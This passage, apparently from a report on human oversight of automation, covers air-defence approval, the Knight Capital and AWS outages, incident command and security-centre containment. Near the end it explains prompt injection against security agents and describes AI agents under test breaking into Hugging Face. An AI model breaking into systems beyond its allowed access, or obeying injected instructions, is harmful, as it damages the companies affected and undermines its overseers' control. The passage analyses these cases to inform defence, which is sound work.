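The last row uses Swain and Guttmann's equation for high dependence, which seems realistic for two people in the same van. Under that assumption, the second approver prevents fewer than half of the wrongful shots and still makes the crew more likely to let a real attacker through. That may be a good trade when there are thousands of friendly flights for every missile, but a very bad one during a mass attack. The table also leaves out the time the second approval takes.

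When a crew has about a minute to decide, the most useful second person is someone with different information and an open line to the battery. If nobody like that is available, having engineers narrow the criteria for a hostile target beforehand can help more than having another person watch the same screen.

### What American policy requires

US policy permits both consent and veto. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous. Weapons that select targets themselves while an operator watches and can stop them count as operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

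The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The exemption covers situations in which waiting for an operator's consent would take too long, but supervised operation may not be safe when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

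The directive also calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching a system's automatic functions on and off. A crew with these might have avoided the F-18 shooting. But the directive doesn't quantify "appropriate" or specify how many people must supervise a weapon or how many seconds they must have. Hawley found an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences just as vague. In his experience, developers considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

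Congress has since asked for more information without changing that standard. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report periodically through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress can learn from these reports which weapons officials have approved, but a crew's chances of stopping a wrong shot depend on its training, its links to other units and the mode it has selected.

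## Stopping faulty automation at Knight Capital and Amazon Web Services

Faulty trading software repeats a small mistake thousands of times, so people who stop it late still prevent some of the damage, whereas a missile crew makes one decision and usually can't take it back. The people stopping the software have no fixed deadline, but each minute of delay costs money.

On 1 August 2012, a fault of this kind cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. In about 45 minutes, its software made over four million unintended trades, nearly 1,500 a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The details below come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

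### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part.

The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

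Knight began installing the new code on eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on the old Power Peg code, which turned 212 customer orders into millions. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

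### Ninety minutes of unread warnings

The first usable sign of trouble came at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. SMARS was processing some early orders, and another Knight system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the opening. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

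Few of the crews in earlier sections had anything like 89 minutes. Social loafing may have contributed, since the emails went to a group, but a simpler explanation is that nobody was assigned to read them.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so whoever was watching had to know it. The screen also raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these ones came from. Additional people watching the screen would have had the same delayed figures and the same difficulty tracing the positions.

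### The missing check and the missing stop

Knight had no second check before the new code went live and no rule for disconnecting SMARS once something went wrong. Adding a person would have fixed only the lack of a second check.

A second technician would have had days to do a check that perhaps took a few minutes. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. That is probably right, although the Berlin experiments suggest that people check less when a colleague is nearly always correct. A reviewer working from the same incomplete list of servers would also have missed the eighth server. A short program is well suited to comparing the files on all eight servers, with a person looking at any mismatch.

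Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. A rule for when to stop the system would have helped regardless of what caused the fault. The SEC wrote that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but it is unclear from the SEC's order whether anyone in the building had the authority to disconnect SMARS.

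One of their attempted fixes, uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working, made the problem worse. Returning software to its previous version, called a rollback, is often a sensible first move. But the previous version still contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that switched it on. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share going to faulty ones rose from one in eight to all of them.

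To roll back safely, the staff had to understand the fault at least well enough to know that the old version was harmless. They could have disconnected SMARS first, without a diagnosis, and then taken as long as they needed to find the missed server.

Operators have reason to hesitate, since a needless stop leaves customers' orders unfilled and embarrasses whoever ordered it. Suppose such a stop would have cost Knight $1 million, an invented figure. The actual fault cost about $10 million a minute on average, so waiting five more minutes to confirm a real fault would cost about $50 million. On those figures, stopping at once has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2 percent. Nobody at Knight knew the cost per minute that morning, which is why a firm should work out its threshold beforehand.

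Software could also have stopped the trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, and at that rate would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that level might have interrupted ordinary business too often, but even a limit of $100 million would have cut off trading in under a minute. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but SMARS had nothing similar.

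### Nine signatures

The SEC brought its case against the firm rather than the technician. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges, and their chief executives to certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate in March 2012. It stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he didn't notice the faulty wording. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. All nine believed that Knight complied, but the reviews they relied on had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Because they all relied on the same incomplete reviews, having nine people sign instead of one added very little assurance.

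Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

### How two programs emptied an address record

In October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had to switch off automation, something Knight's staff had not done in time. AWS gives its own account of the incident in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

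The fault began in DNS, the system that translates names, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses of computers. DynamoDB, an AWS database on which many other AWS services depend, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. Programs update them because people couldn't keep up. One program, the Planner, writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans. The copies run independently in separate zones so that updates continue if one copy fails.

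Late on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other in Northern Virginia:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started installing it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
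4. The other Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just gone into force.

This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in a state that none of the three Enactor copies could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Running several copies protected AWS if one failed, but did not prevent bad timing between two working copies from causing an outage.

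The times below are Pacific time.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record empties. New connections to DynamoDB fail. |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source of the problem. |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary measures repair internal tools that the engineers need for the recovery. |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records. |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the overloaded system that manages AWS's physical servers. |
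| 5:28 a.m. | That system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings has built up behind it. |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects a problem with the automatic health checks on network equipment. |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic response to failed health checks. |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual computers normally. |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch the automatic response back on. |
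| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends, by AWS's count. |

Engineers took 50 minutes to find the original fault, another hour and 47 minutes to repair it, and the remaining 12 hours to deal with its consequences.

The system that manages the physical servers has to contact each one every few minutes, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to re-establish contact with a huge number of servers. The attempts took so long that they expired before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so the engineers had to reason from how the system worked, as a reactor crew does when it runs out of procedures. They moved carefully and tried several remedies before one worked.

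Working machines then began failing their health checks because AWS was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. The automation took them out, put them back when they passed, and took them out again when they failed. This overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that removed still more capacity. AWS switched off that response at 9:36 a.m., which brought the working machines back.

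AWS afterwards switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks could remove from a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines. A similar limit would have suited Knight, because it still lets automation act faster than any person but restricts the harm it can do before someone has to check it.

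In its own account, AWS describes the machines in far more detail than the people. It does not disclose how many engineers took part, who led them, or who had to approve switching off the automation, so readers can't tell whether a larger or smaller team would have been faster. One engineer could not plausibly have done all the work, since several different systems failed over more than 14 hours.

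### One commander and several jobs

Many software companies put an incident commander in charge of responding to an outage. They borrowed the idea from American emergency services, which use it for wildfires and earthquakes. Google's *Incident Management Guide* describes three main roles in the company's version. The commander coordinates the whole response, the operations lead runs the repair, and the communications lead keeps everyone else informed so that engineers working on the repair don't also have to answer questions from other departments, such as sales.

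An engineer called at three in the morning starts out alone. Maguire's *How Many Is Too Much?* quotes a rule for this case from a 2016 book on Google's methods: "De facto, the commander holds all positions that they have not delegated." The lone engineer is therefore the commander and does every job. When a second person arrives, the commander hands over one job and keeps the rest. One accountable operator can then grow into a team without leaving any task unassigned, as reading the emails was at Knight.

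The commander is responsible for how the response is run, not for the fault. According to O'Reilly's *Effortless Incident Management*, the commander doesn't have to be the person who knows the broken system best. It may be better if the commander isn't, because the best expert can then concentrate on the repair. A nuclear shift manager stays out of the step-by-step work for a similar reason.

An outage as long as the one at AWS will outlast anyone's shift, so someone else has to take over command. O'Reilly's guidance allows this once the new leader has all the necessary context, and everyone involved should know at all times who is leading. Google's *Managing Incidents* calls for a "clear, live handoff". If the two people talk directly, the newcomer can ask questions and confirm aloud that he or she has taken over, which the pilots of Air France 447 did not do when they took control from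 each other.

Google considers keeping a running written record to be the incident commander's most important responsibility. Most of its teams keep the record in Google Docs, but the engineers who repair Google Docs use a different product so that they still have a record when Google Docs fails. AWS had a similar problem during its outage, when its engineers had to repair some of their own tools first. Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support system had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty subsystem still blocked them.

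Google's *Incident Response* also advises staff to declare incidents "early and often". If someone at Knight had declared one at 8:15, they would have had more than an hour to look for Power Peg before it cost the firm any money.

Naming a commander doesn't settle who may stop the system. If engineers had to find the commander and explain the problem before disconnecting anything, a three-minute delay would have cost Knight about $30 million. For a system that is safe when off, it makes more sense to let any on-call engineer stop it, and to require the commander's approval and a second person's check before anyone restarts it. Restarting needs the stricter rule because it can bring the fault back and there is usually time to think first, while the loss from a mistaken stop is usually known.

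The same rule would be dangerous where stopping does harm. At Three Mile Island, the crew could control the emergency pumps and reduced their flow. AWS could switch off its DNS automation worldwide, but it depends on that automation to add capacity and route around broken hardware, so someone has to do that work while it is off. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand whether each system is safe to turn off.

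### Eight engineers and a closed shop

These guides set out what companies think people should do. In his master's thesis at Lund University, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) reconstructed what engineers did during one outage at Etsy, an online marketplace. A 2020 summary with the same title gives the timeline.

On 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, Etsy's home page began showing customers a generic list of items instead of personalised ones. Eight engineers worked on the problem. Allspaw collected their chat messages, the logs of the graphs they opened, the alerts, and the times of their code changes. He then interviewed them, using these records to prompt their memories. This method, called process tracing, is more reliable than just asking people afterwards how they solved a problem, because researchers can check their accounts against the records.

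Reports of trouble started at 1:06 p.m. By 1:18 somebody had noticed that a request for the page's sidebar data had become very slow. A minute later the engineers were discussing whether to turn the sidebar off, though they didn't yet know the cause. At 1:32 they traced the errors to a single closed shop, and at 1:36 they discovered that a post on Etsy's blog linked to it. At about 1:40 they brought in someone from the blog's team and decided to take the post down. The sidebar came back between 2:00 and 2:15.

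Nearly all of the engineers' actions were meant to limit the damage and stabilize the site rather than fully restore it immediately. They also paused other software changes. Knight's staff had more reason to take both precautions.

Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in the diagnosis. The engineers first looked for a recent change to the software. When that didn't explain the problem, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They then chose the possibility that came most easily to mind, because it resembled a recent failure or a memorably difficult one. These shortcuts are fast but can mislead. Looking for the latest change would have led Knight's staff to the right piece of work, but undoing it was the wrong response.

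Allspaw's fourth rule describes how the engineers relied more on a colleague's review than on automated tests before changing the live site. Twice they didn't wait for the tests to finish. They decided mostly by agreement among peers. A colleague who already knows what is going on can read a short change quickly, so this is one of the quickest second checks in any of the cases so far. But the study covers one outage at one company, so it can't show how often such a review lets a bad change through.

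### When another responder slows the repair

A larger study suggests that a commander can slow the response. For her doctoral research, presented in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire (2020) examined 62 cases of engineers responding to service outages in four organisations. The cases ranged from minor disruptions to some that might have threatened the organisation's survival. She concluded that incident command can be "counterproductive to fast resolution".

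She starts from what she calls the coordination paradox. Nobody completely understands a large software system, so an unusual failure needs several people with different knowledge, but each extra person adds to the work of coordinating. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026), a practitioner's account of why outages are hard to handle, similarly notes that each team knows its own part of the software, while failures spread across many parts.

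If every decision goes through the commander, the commander must follow the technical details while directing the team. As the failure spreads, the commander falls behind on one of those jobs and the rest of the team has to wait. Maguire found that engineers coped by changing how they worked together as the outage developed. They took the initiative, called in people they knew could help, and filled in for the commander. She calls this adaptive choreography and recommends treating incident command as one role among several.

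Maguire's research is better evidence for looser command than for no command. The most serious outages are the most likely to have a formal commander and to last a long time, so a correlation between commanders and long outages wouldn't prove that commanders cause delay. She was also leading research at a company that turned such findings into incident-response products. A company can keep one person accountable for the response without making that person approve every step.

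New responders slow the response mainly because somebody has to explain the situation to them. Allspaw (2021) describes this as a trade-off, since explaining takes attention away from the incident.

Suppose *n* engineers would finish the repair in *T* minutes, and briefing a newcomer takes *b* minutes of the newcomer's time and *b* minutes of one engineer's. If they can divide the work perfectly, the *n* + 1 people share *nT* minutes of repair work and 2*b* minutes of briefing. They finish in (*nT* + 2*b*)/(*n* + 1) minutes, so adding the newcomer speeds up the repair only if *T* is greater than 2*b*.

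With a ten-minute briefing, a newcomer speeds up the repair only if more than 20 minutes of work remain. Three engineers with an hour of work left would finish in 50 minutes with a fourth person's help. With 12 minutes left, they would take 14. If the newcomer can learn everything from a written record, such as Google's incident document, no engineer has to stop working and the threshold falls from 2*b* to *b*, which is a good reason to keep one.

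Real repairs don't divide so neatly, so extra people are usually less useful than the formula suggests, unless they have knowledge or access that the others lack. Etsy's engineers called in one person from the blog team once they knew that the blog was involved. A general call for help half an hour earlier would probably have brought in several people with nothing to do. Engineers also don't know *T* during an outage. If the team has no promising explanation, it is safer to assume that the outage is far from over and call for help.

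People who only watch can also be a burden. Incident chat channels may have several hundred participants, according to *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response*, an earlier paper by Maguire. Watching lets people see when their help will be needed, but onlookers can become so distracting that the core team moves to a private channel. The public record then no longer matches the work, and anyone who joins later needs a longer briefing.

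### AI agents as responders

Software could reduce some of these delays. Google's guide lists analysing an incident's likely cause and suggesting remedies to the engineer on call among the tasks that companies can automate. An AI agent that can read the chat and the logs doesn't need an engineer to brief it. But somebody has to check its suggestions, and following up a plausible but wrong explanation takes as long as if a colleague had proposed it. The useful measure is therefore how quickly the whole team recovers with and without the agent, since an agent's score at naming the causes of past outages leaves out the time lost to bad suggestions.

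The Surfing Complexity post *Life comes at you fast* expresses doubt that AI will make services more reliable. It argues that language models are poorly suited to preventing saturation, which happens when a system receives more work than it can handle, and are more likely to cause it by adding to demand. Saturation is a serious problem, as AWS's overloaded server-management system showed. But the post is one practitioner's opinion about where outages come from, and an AI agent could still be good at diagnosing them.

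Letting an agent carry out repairs is riskier than letting it suggest them. An agent that followed the engineers' rule of thumb and undid the latest change would have repeated Knight's mistake, possibly on all seven servers within seconds. A company could limit an agent to small, easily reversed actions and have an engineer approve the rest. As in Berlin, that engineer would probably check less carefully if the agent was usually right.

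## Cyberattacks and who approves automated containment

The Knight and AWS incidents were accidents. In a cyberattack, an intruder may be copying files or breaking into another computer while the defenders decide what to do, so security software can act before anyone has looked at the problem. It can isolate a computer by cutting its network connections, disable an account, or block traffic to and from an outside address. Security staff call this containment because it stops an attack from spreading but doesn't remove it.

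Containment harms the defender when the software detects an attack that isn't happening, and often when the attack is real, because the isolated computer was usually doing something useful. Disabling a stolen account locks out its owner as well as the thief. An attacker who works out what triggers the software could set it off on purpose to make the organisation shut down its own systems. But waiting can do more harm, because staff can reconnect a computer but can't take back stolen files.

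The current US guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), allows for both automatic and manual containment. This third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organisations consider letting software carry out some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff be able to choose and carry out containment themselves. Some organisations deliberately let an intruder continue in a closely watched area to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems.

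### What each action costs to undo

Whether an action needs approval should depend on how many people it affects and how hard it is to reverse. The ranking below is approximate, and the order would differ between organisations.

| Action | Who loses something | Undoing a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine one file | Usually the users of one program | Restore the file, in minutes |
| Block one outside address | Anyone who needs that address | Remove the block, in minutes |
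| Isolate one laptop or disable one person's account | One person | Reconnect or re-enable, in minutes |
| Isolate a shared server | Everyone who uses its services | Reconnect in minutes, then catch up on missed work |
| Cancel a credential that several programs share | Everyone who relies on those programs | Issue a new one and install it everywhere |
| Wipe and rebuild a critical service | Possibly the whole organisation | Hours or days, and some evidence may be gone |

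The last column covers only the technical work. Reconnecting a hospital's server may take a minute, but that doesn't help a patient who missed a dose while it was offline. Identical servers can therefore need different rules, depending on what people use them for.

Some preparation makes containment easier. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials that give as little access as possible. A stolen credential then expires without anyone's approval, and cancelling it early causes less disruption.

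### Who does what in a security centre

Many large organisations run a security operations centre to watch for attacks, or pay another company to do it. Monitoring software sends alerts to a first-line analyst, who decides which ones need attention, a step called triage.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts' work at a large university, where two of the researchers spent 14 months in the job. For a typical alert, an analyst looked up whether an outside address was known to be malicious, searched the logs for the university computer that had contacted it, then matched that computer to a device and the device to a person. Each step used a different system, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding whether the alert was a real attack took a small part of the time.

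If an alert looks serious, a more experienced analyst usually investigates. Nelson and colleagues suggest naming an incident lead for each incident, a role much like the incident commander's in a software outage. The owner of the affected service knows who depends on it and what to restore first. Senior managers may keep the most disruptive decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves.

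Under the guidance, organisations should write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Without such a policy, an analyst alone at night may be able to isolate a server but not know whether they are allowed to.

A rule that two people must approve containment can be hard to staff. The university centre had two full-time analysts and 10 to 20 student analysts, who each worked 10 to 20 hours a week. Spread evenly over the 168 hours of a week, their hours would put between one and three people on duty at a time. For much of the night, the second approver would have to be someone at home.

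### Fast attacks and long queues

The time available to approve containment can vary widely within one attack. The security website ZeroHunt describes an intrusion by an AI agent that the company Sysdig observed in May 2026. The agent obtained login credentials and first used them on the victim's cloud account 48 minutes later. It later copied the victim's database in 113 seconds. A ten-minute wait for approval might have made no difference during those 48 minutes, but it would have been far too long once the copying started.

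According to ZeroHunt, ordinary monitoring software probably wouldn't have sorted the first alert before the copying was over. If so, the defenders would have run out of time before anyone had to approve anything. But this is a second-hand account of one case, so it doesn't show how fast attackers usually are.

Real attacks are also hard to find among the false alarms. In an invented example, a centre receives 300 alerts during an eight-hour night shift, and three are real attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the centre has 25 hours of work, and one analyst can check only 96 alerts. Two analysts can check 192 if they divide the alerts, but only 96 if both have to check every alert. Software that isolated a computer after every alert would do so wrongly 297 times.

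Nelson and colleagues recommend filtering because there are so many events, and it removes many false alarms before a person sees them. The alarms that remain can still exhaust analysts. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research linking analysts' burnout to workload, poor support from managers and the number of false alarms. Analysts who spend their shifts dismissing false alarms are more likely to dismiss a real one. But in one study they cite, security staff complained less about false alarms than about their organisations, for example about managers who cared mostly about performance figures.

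### One hospital server under four rules

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a hospital's security software detects that the drug-chart server is copying an unusual number of files. The cause might be an intruder who will reach other servers at 3:20, or a backup that a contractor rescheduled from midnight without telling the security team.

One analyst is on duty and spends 10 minutes checking the logs, which show that the copying is unusual but not why it is happening. The server's owner, who knows about the backup, is asleep at home, and the analyst needs another 15 minutes to reach and brief her. These times are invented.

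| Rule | If it is an attack | If it is the backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software acts, then notifies | Software isolates the server at 3:00 | Wards lose the drug charts from 3:00 to 3:25 |
| One analyst approves | The analyst isolates it at 3:10 | Wards lose the drug charts from 3:10 to 3:25 |
| Analyst and owner both approve | They isolate it at 3:25, five minutes too late to stop the spread | Wards keep the drug charts |
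| Software acts within pre-approved limits | At 3:00 software blocks the server's connections except those to the wards, and at 3:25 the analyst and owner isolate it fully | Wards keep the drug charts, but the backup fails |

Letting the system act first and notify people afterwards protects the other servers best, but it gives people less control than a missile crew's veto, because nobody sees the action until it has happened. Nurses may be able to manage with paper charts for 25 minutes, but only if the hospital has prepared them.

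When one analyst approves, the server stays connected for ten more minutes, and the wards may still lose their charts unnecessarily. The table is based on the assumption that an unsure analyst isolates the server. An analyst who fears blame for cutting off the wards may wait instead, and then the intruder reaches the other servers at 3:20. The hospital should decide beforehand what an unsure analyst ought to do.

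The two-person rule avoids the mistake with the backup because the server's owner knows something the analyst doesn't. A second analyst reading the same logs would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion. But the owner may know little about attacks, and she has to answer to the wards if the server goes down, so she may be too quick to refuse containment.

Pre-approved action works best in this example. Several people still agree to the containment, but in advance, when they have time to debate it. The owner lists the connections that the wards need, the security team checks that the others can safely be cut, and someone tests the arrangement. The software can then act at 3 a.m. without waiting for approval.

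Limits could cover which machines the software may act on, how many it may isolate in an hour, and how long a block lasts. A cap on the number of machines resembles the limit AWS put on its health checks, and it also restricts what an attacker could achieve by triggering the software on purpose. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering duration, from an emergency measure that must end within hours to a permanent one. Ending a block automatically is risky because the intruder regains access if nobody has investigated by then.

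The partial block has weaknesses too. The intruder can still damage the drug charts and may reach the ward computers through the connections that stay open. The owner's list may also be out of date. If the wards have started using a new pharmacy system since she wrote the list, the software will cut that system off.

### When a second approver is worth the wait

As a rough calculation, suppose a centre gets 1,000 alerts serious enough to consider isolating a server, and 200 are real attacks. One analyst isolates the server in all 200 attacks and mistakenly in 10 percent of the 800 false alarms, or 80 cases. By Swain and Guttmann's equation for high dependence, a second analyst whose approval is required would approve 55 percent of those mistakes and prevent the other 36.

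In exchange, the centre responds later to 200 real attacks. The second approval is worthwhile only if one mistaken isolation does more than about 5.6 times (200/36) as much harm as the delay in one real attack. The calculation leaves out real attacks that the second analyst wrongly refuses to contain. Counting them would make two approvals less attractive.

Isolating a laptop by mistake is unlikely to do much more harm than waiting for approval, so one approval or none should be enough. Disconnecting a whole hospital by mistake might do much more harm than waiting, especially if the wait is short, so a second approval may be justified. By the same reasoning, the system's owner is a better second approver than another analyst when the owner has independent information and can answer quickly.

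The weakness here is that the numbers are invented. NIST doesn't specify in its containment recommendations how many people should approve an action or how often a second person catches a mistake. The field studies of analysts described below don't compare one approver with two either. People who share approval may loaf, as students did in the Berlin experiments, but those students had no opponent to watch for.

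A security centre could use its own old alerts to compare single analysts with pairs. It could mix real attacks with false alarms, assign them at random to single analysts and to pairs, and record mistakes and time taken. In some pairs, the second person should be the service owner. The test would not measure the effect of a tired analyst having to wake somebody up.

### Language models as assistants

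Language models could reduce the delay by helping one analyst understand an alert faster. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. In 31 percent, analysts wanted help with computer commands, often asking what a command did. Another 22 percent were about writing or editing text. Only about 4 percent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

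Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to decide for themselves. That is plausible, but the 4 percent figure probably understates the model's influence. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so they could get something close to a verdict without asking for one. The model also had no access to the centre's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It therefore lacked most of the evidence, which gave analysts less reason to ask it for a verdict.

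The researchers had no data on whether the analysts made better or faster decisions. Use was also uneven, with one analyst asking roughly 600 of the questions.

The AI agent that Banstola and colleagues built at the university did more of the work. It searched the logs, looked up addresses and drafted a report, while the analyst decided what to do. It could read information but not change anything, so a bad run wasted time without disconnecting a computer. During the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. They reused its output in their final reports in more than 90 percent of cases, and the researchers estimate that it saved the heaviest users 30 to 50 percent of their time.

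The time saving is uncertain because the researchers compared recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The reuse figure is also hard to interpret, because analysts may have reused the output after checking it and finding it correct, or because they had stopped checking. The researchers made checking easier by having the agent take screenshots of the pages it consulted. They also found that analysts trusted the agent more after adapting its instructions to their own habits, but greater trust doesn't make the agent more accurate.

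In a smaller 2023 test, a system called HuntGPT cut investigation time by 37 percent. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports this result but notes the test's limited scale.

Most of the people who might have to rely on such agents don't yet want them to make the main decisions. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they handed over more work, they worried less about false alarms and more about omission errors, meaning attacks they would miss by relying on the model. Many still expected to adopt the models because competitors were doing so. The interviews record opinions, and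 the earliest ones predate much of the recent progress in AI, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The interviewees also kept raising prompt injection, which wasn't on the researchers' list of risks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Security agents read logs that contain text from attackers, so hidden instructions might cause an agent that can isolate computers to isolate the wrong ones or fail to isolate the attacker's. The university's read-only design limits that danger, though a manipulated agent could still mislead the analyst.

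An AI summary can also make two approvers less independent. Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries that a model wrote on its own often omitted critical details or contained mistakes. Two approvers who read the same summary will both miss any detail it omits, so one of them should read the original logs.

Some systems already have a single analyst approve an AI's work. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated attack in which analysts reviewed the work of an assistant called CyberAlly and could approve it, escalate it or give feedback. Relying on one analyst is quick, but that person is the only check on the assistant.

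### The defenders at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Software detected the intrusion first. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security data, and the pattern across several signals revealed the attack. The company announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week.

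Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The disclosure credits teams that worked around the clock and doesn't describe any of these steps as automatic.

Whether the rules require one approver or two makes no difference if nobody sees the alert. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the intrusion lasted four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that getting a responder's attention had been a problem, although the disclosure doesn't give the time between the first signal and the first human response.

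Hugging Face also used language-model agents during the investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. A centre that relies on an AI assistant to help one analyst do the work of two should therefore test it on real attack data before an incident.

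The company also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Coordinating with OpenAI took longer. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day of the announcement. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began revoking the credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

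OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack, according to Fortune (2026), but the credentials had to be revoked right away. Hugging Face had the authority to revoke them itself, so it didn't have to wait four more days for OpenAI to work out where the attack had come from.

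## Laws on who must oversee and who answers

NIST's guidance leaves each organisation to decide who must approve the containment of an attack. But the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, and for one kind of system it sets a minimum number of people.

### The general duty

The duty covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or score people's credit. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

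The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff, so it may use one overseer or several. Authority may be the hardest of the four to provide at night, when a lone analyst may not know what they are allowed to disconnect.

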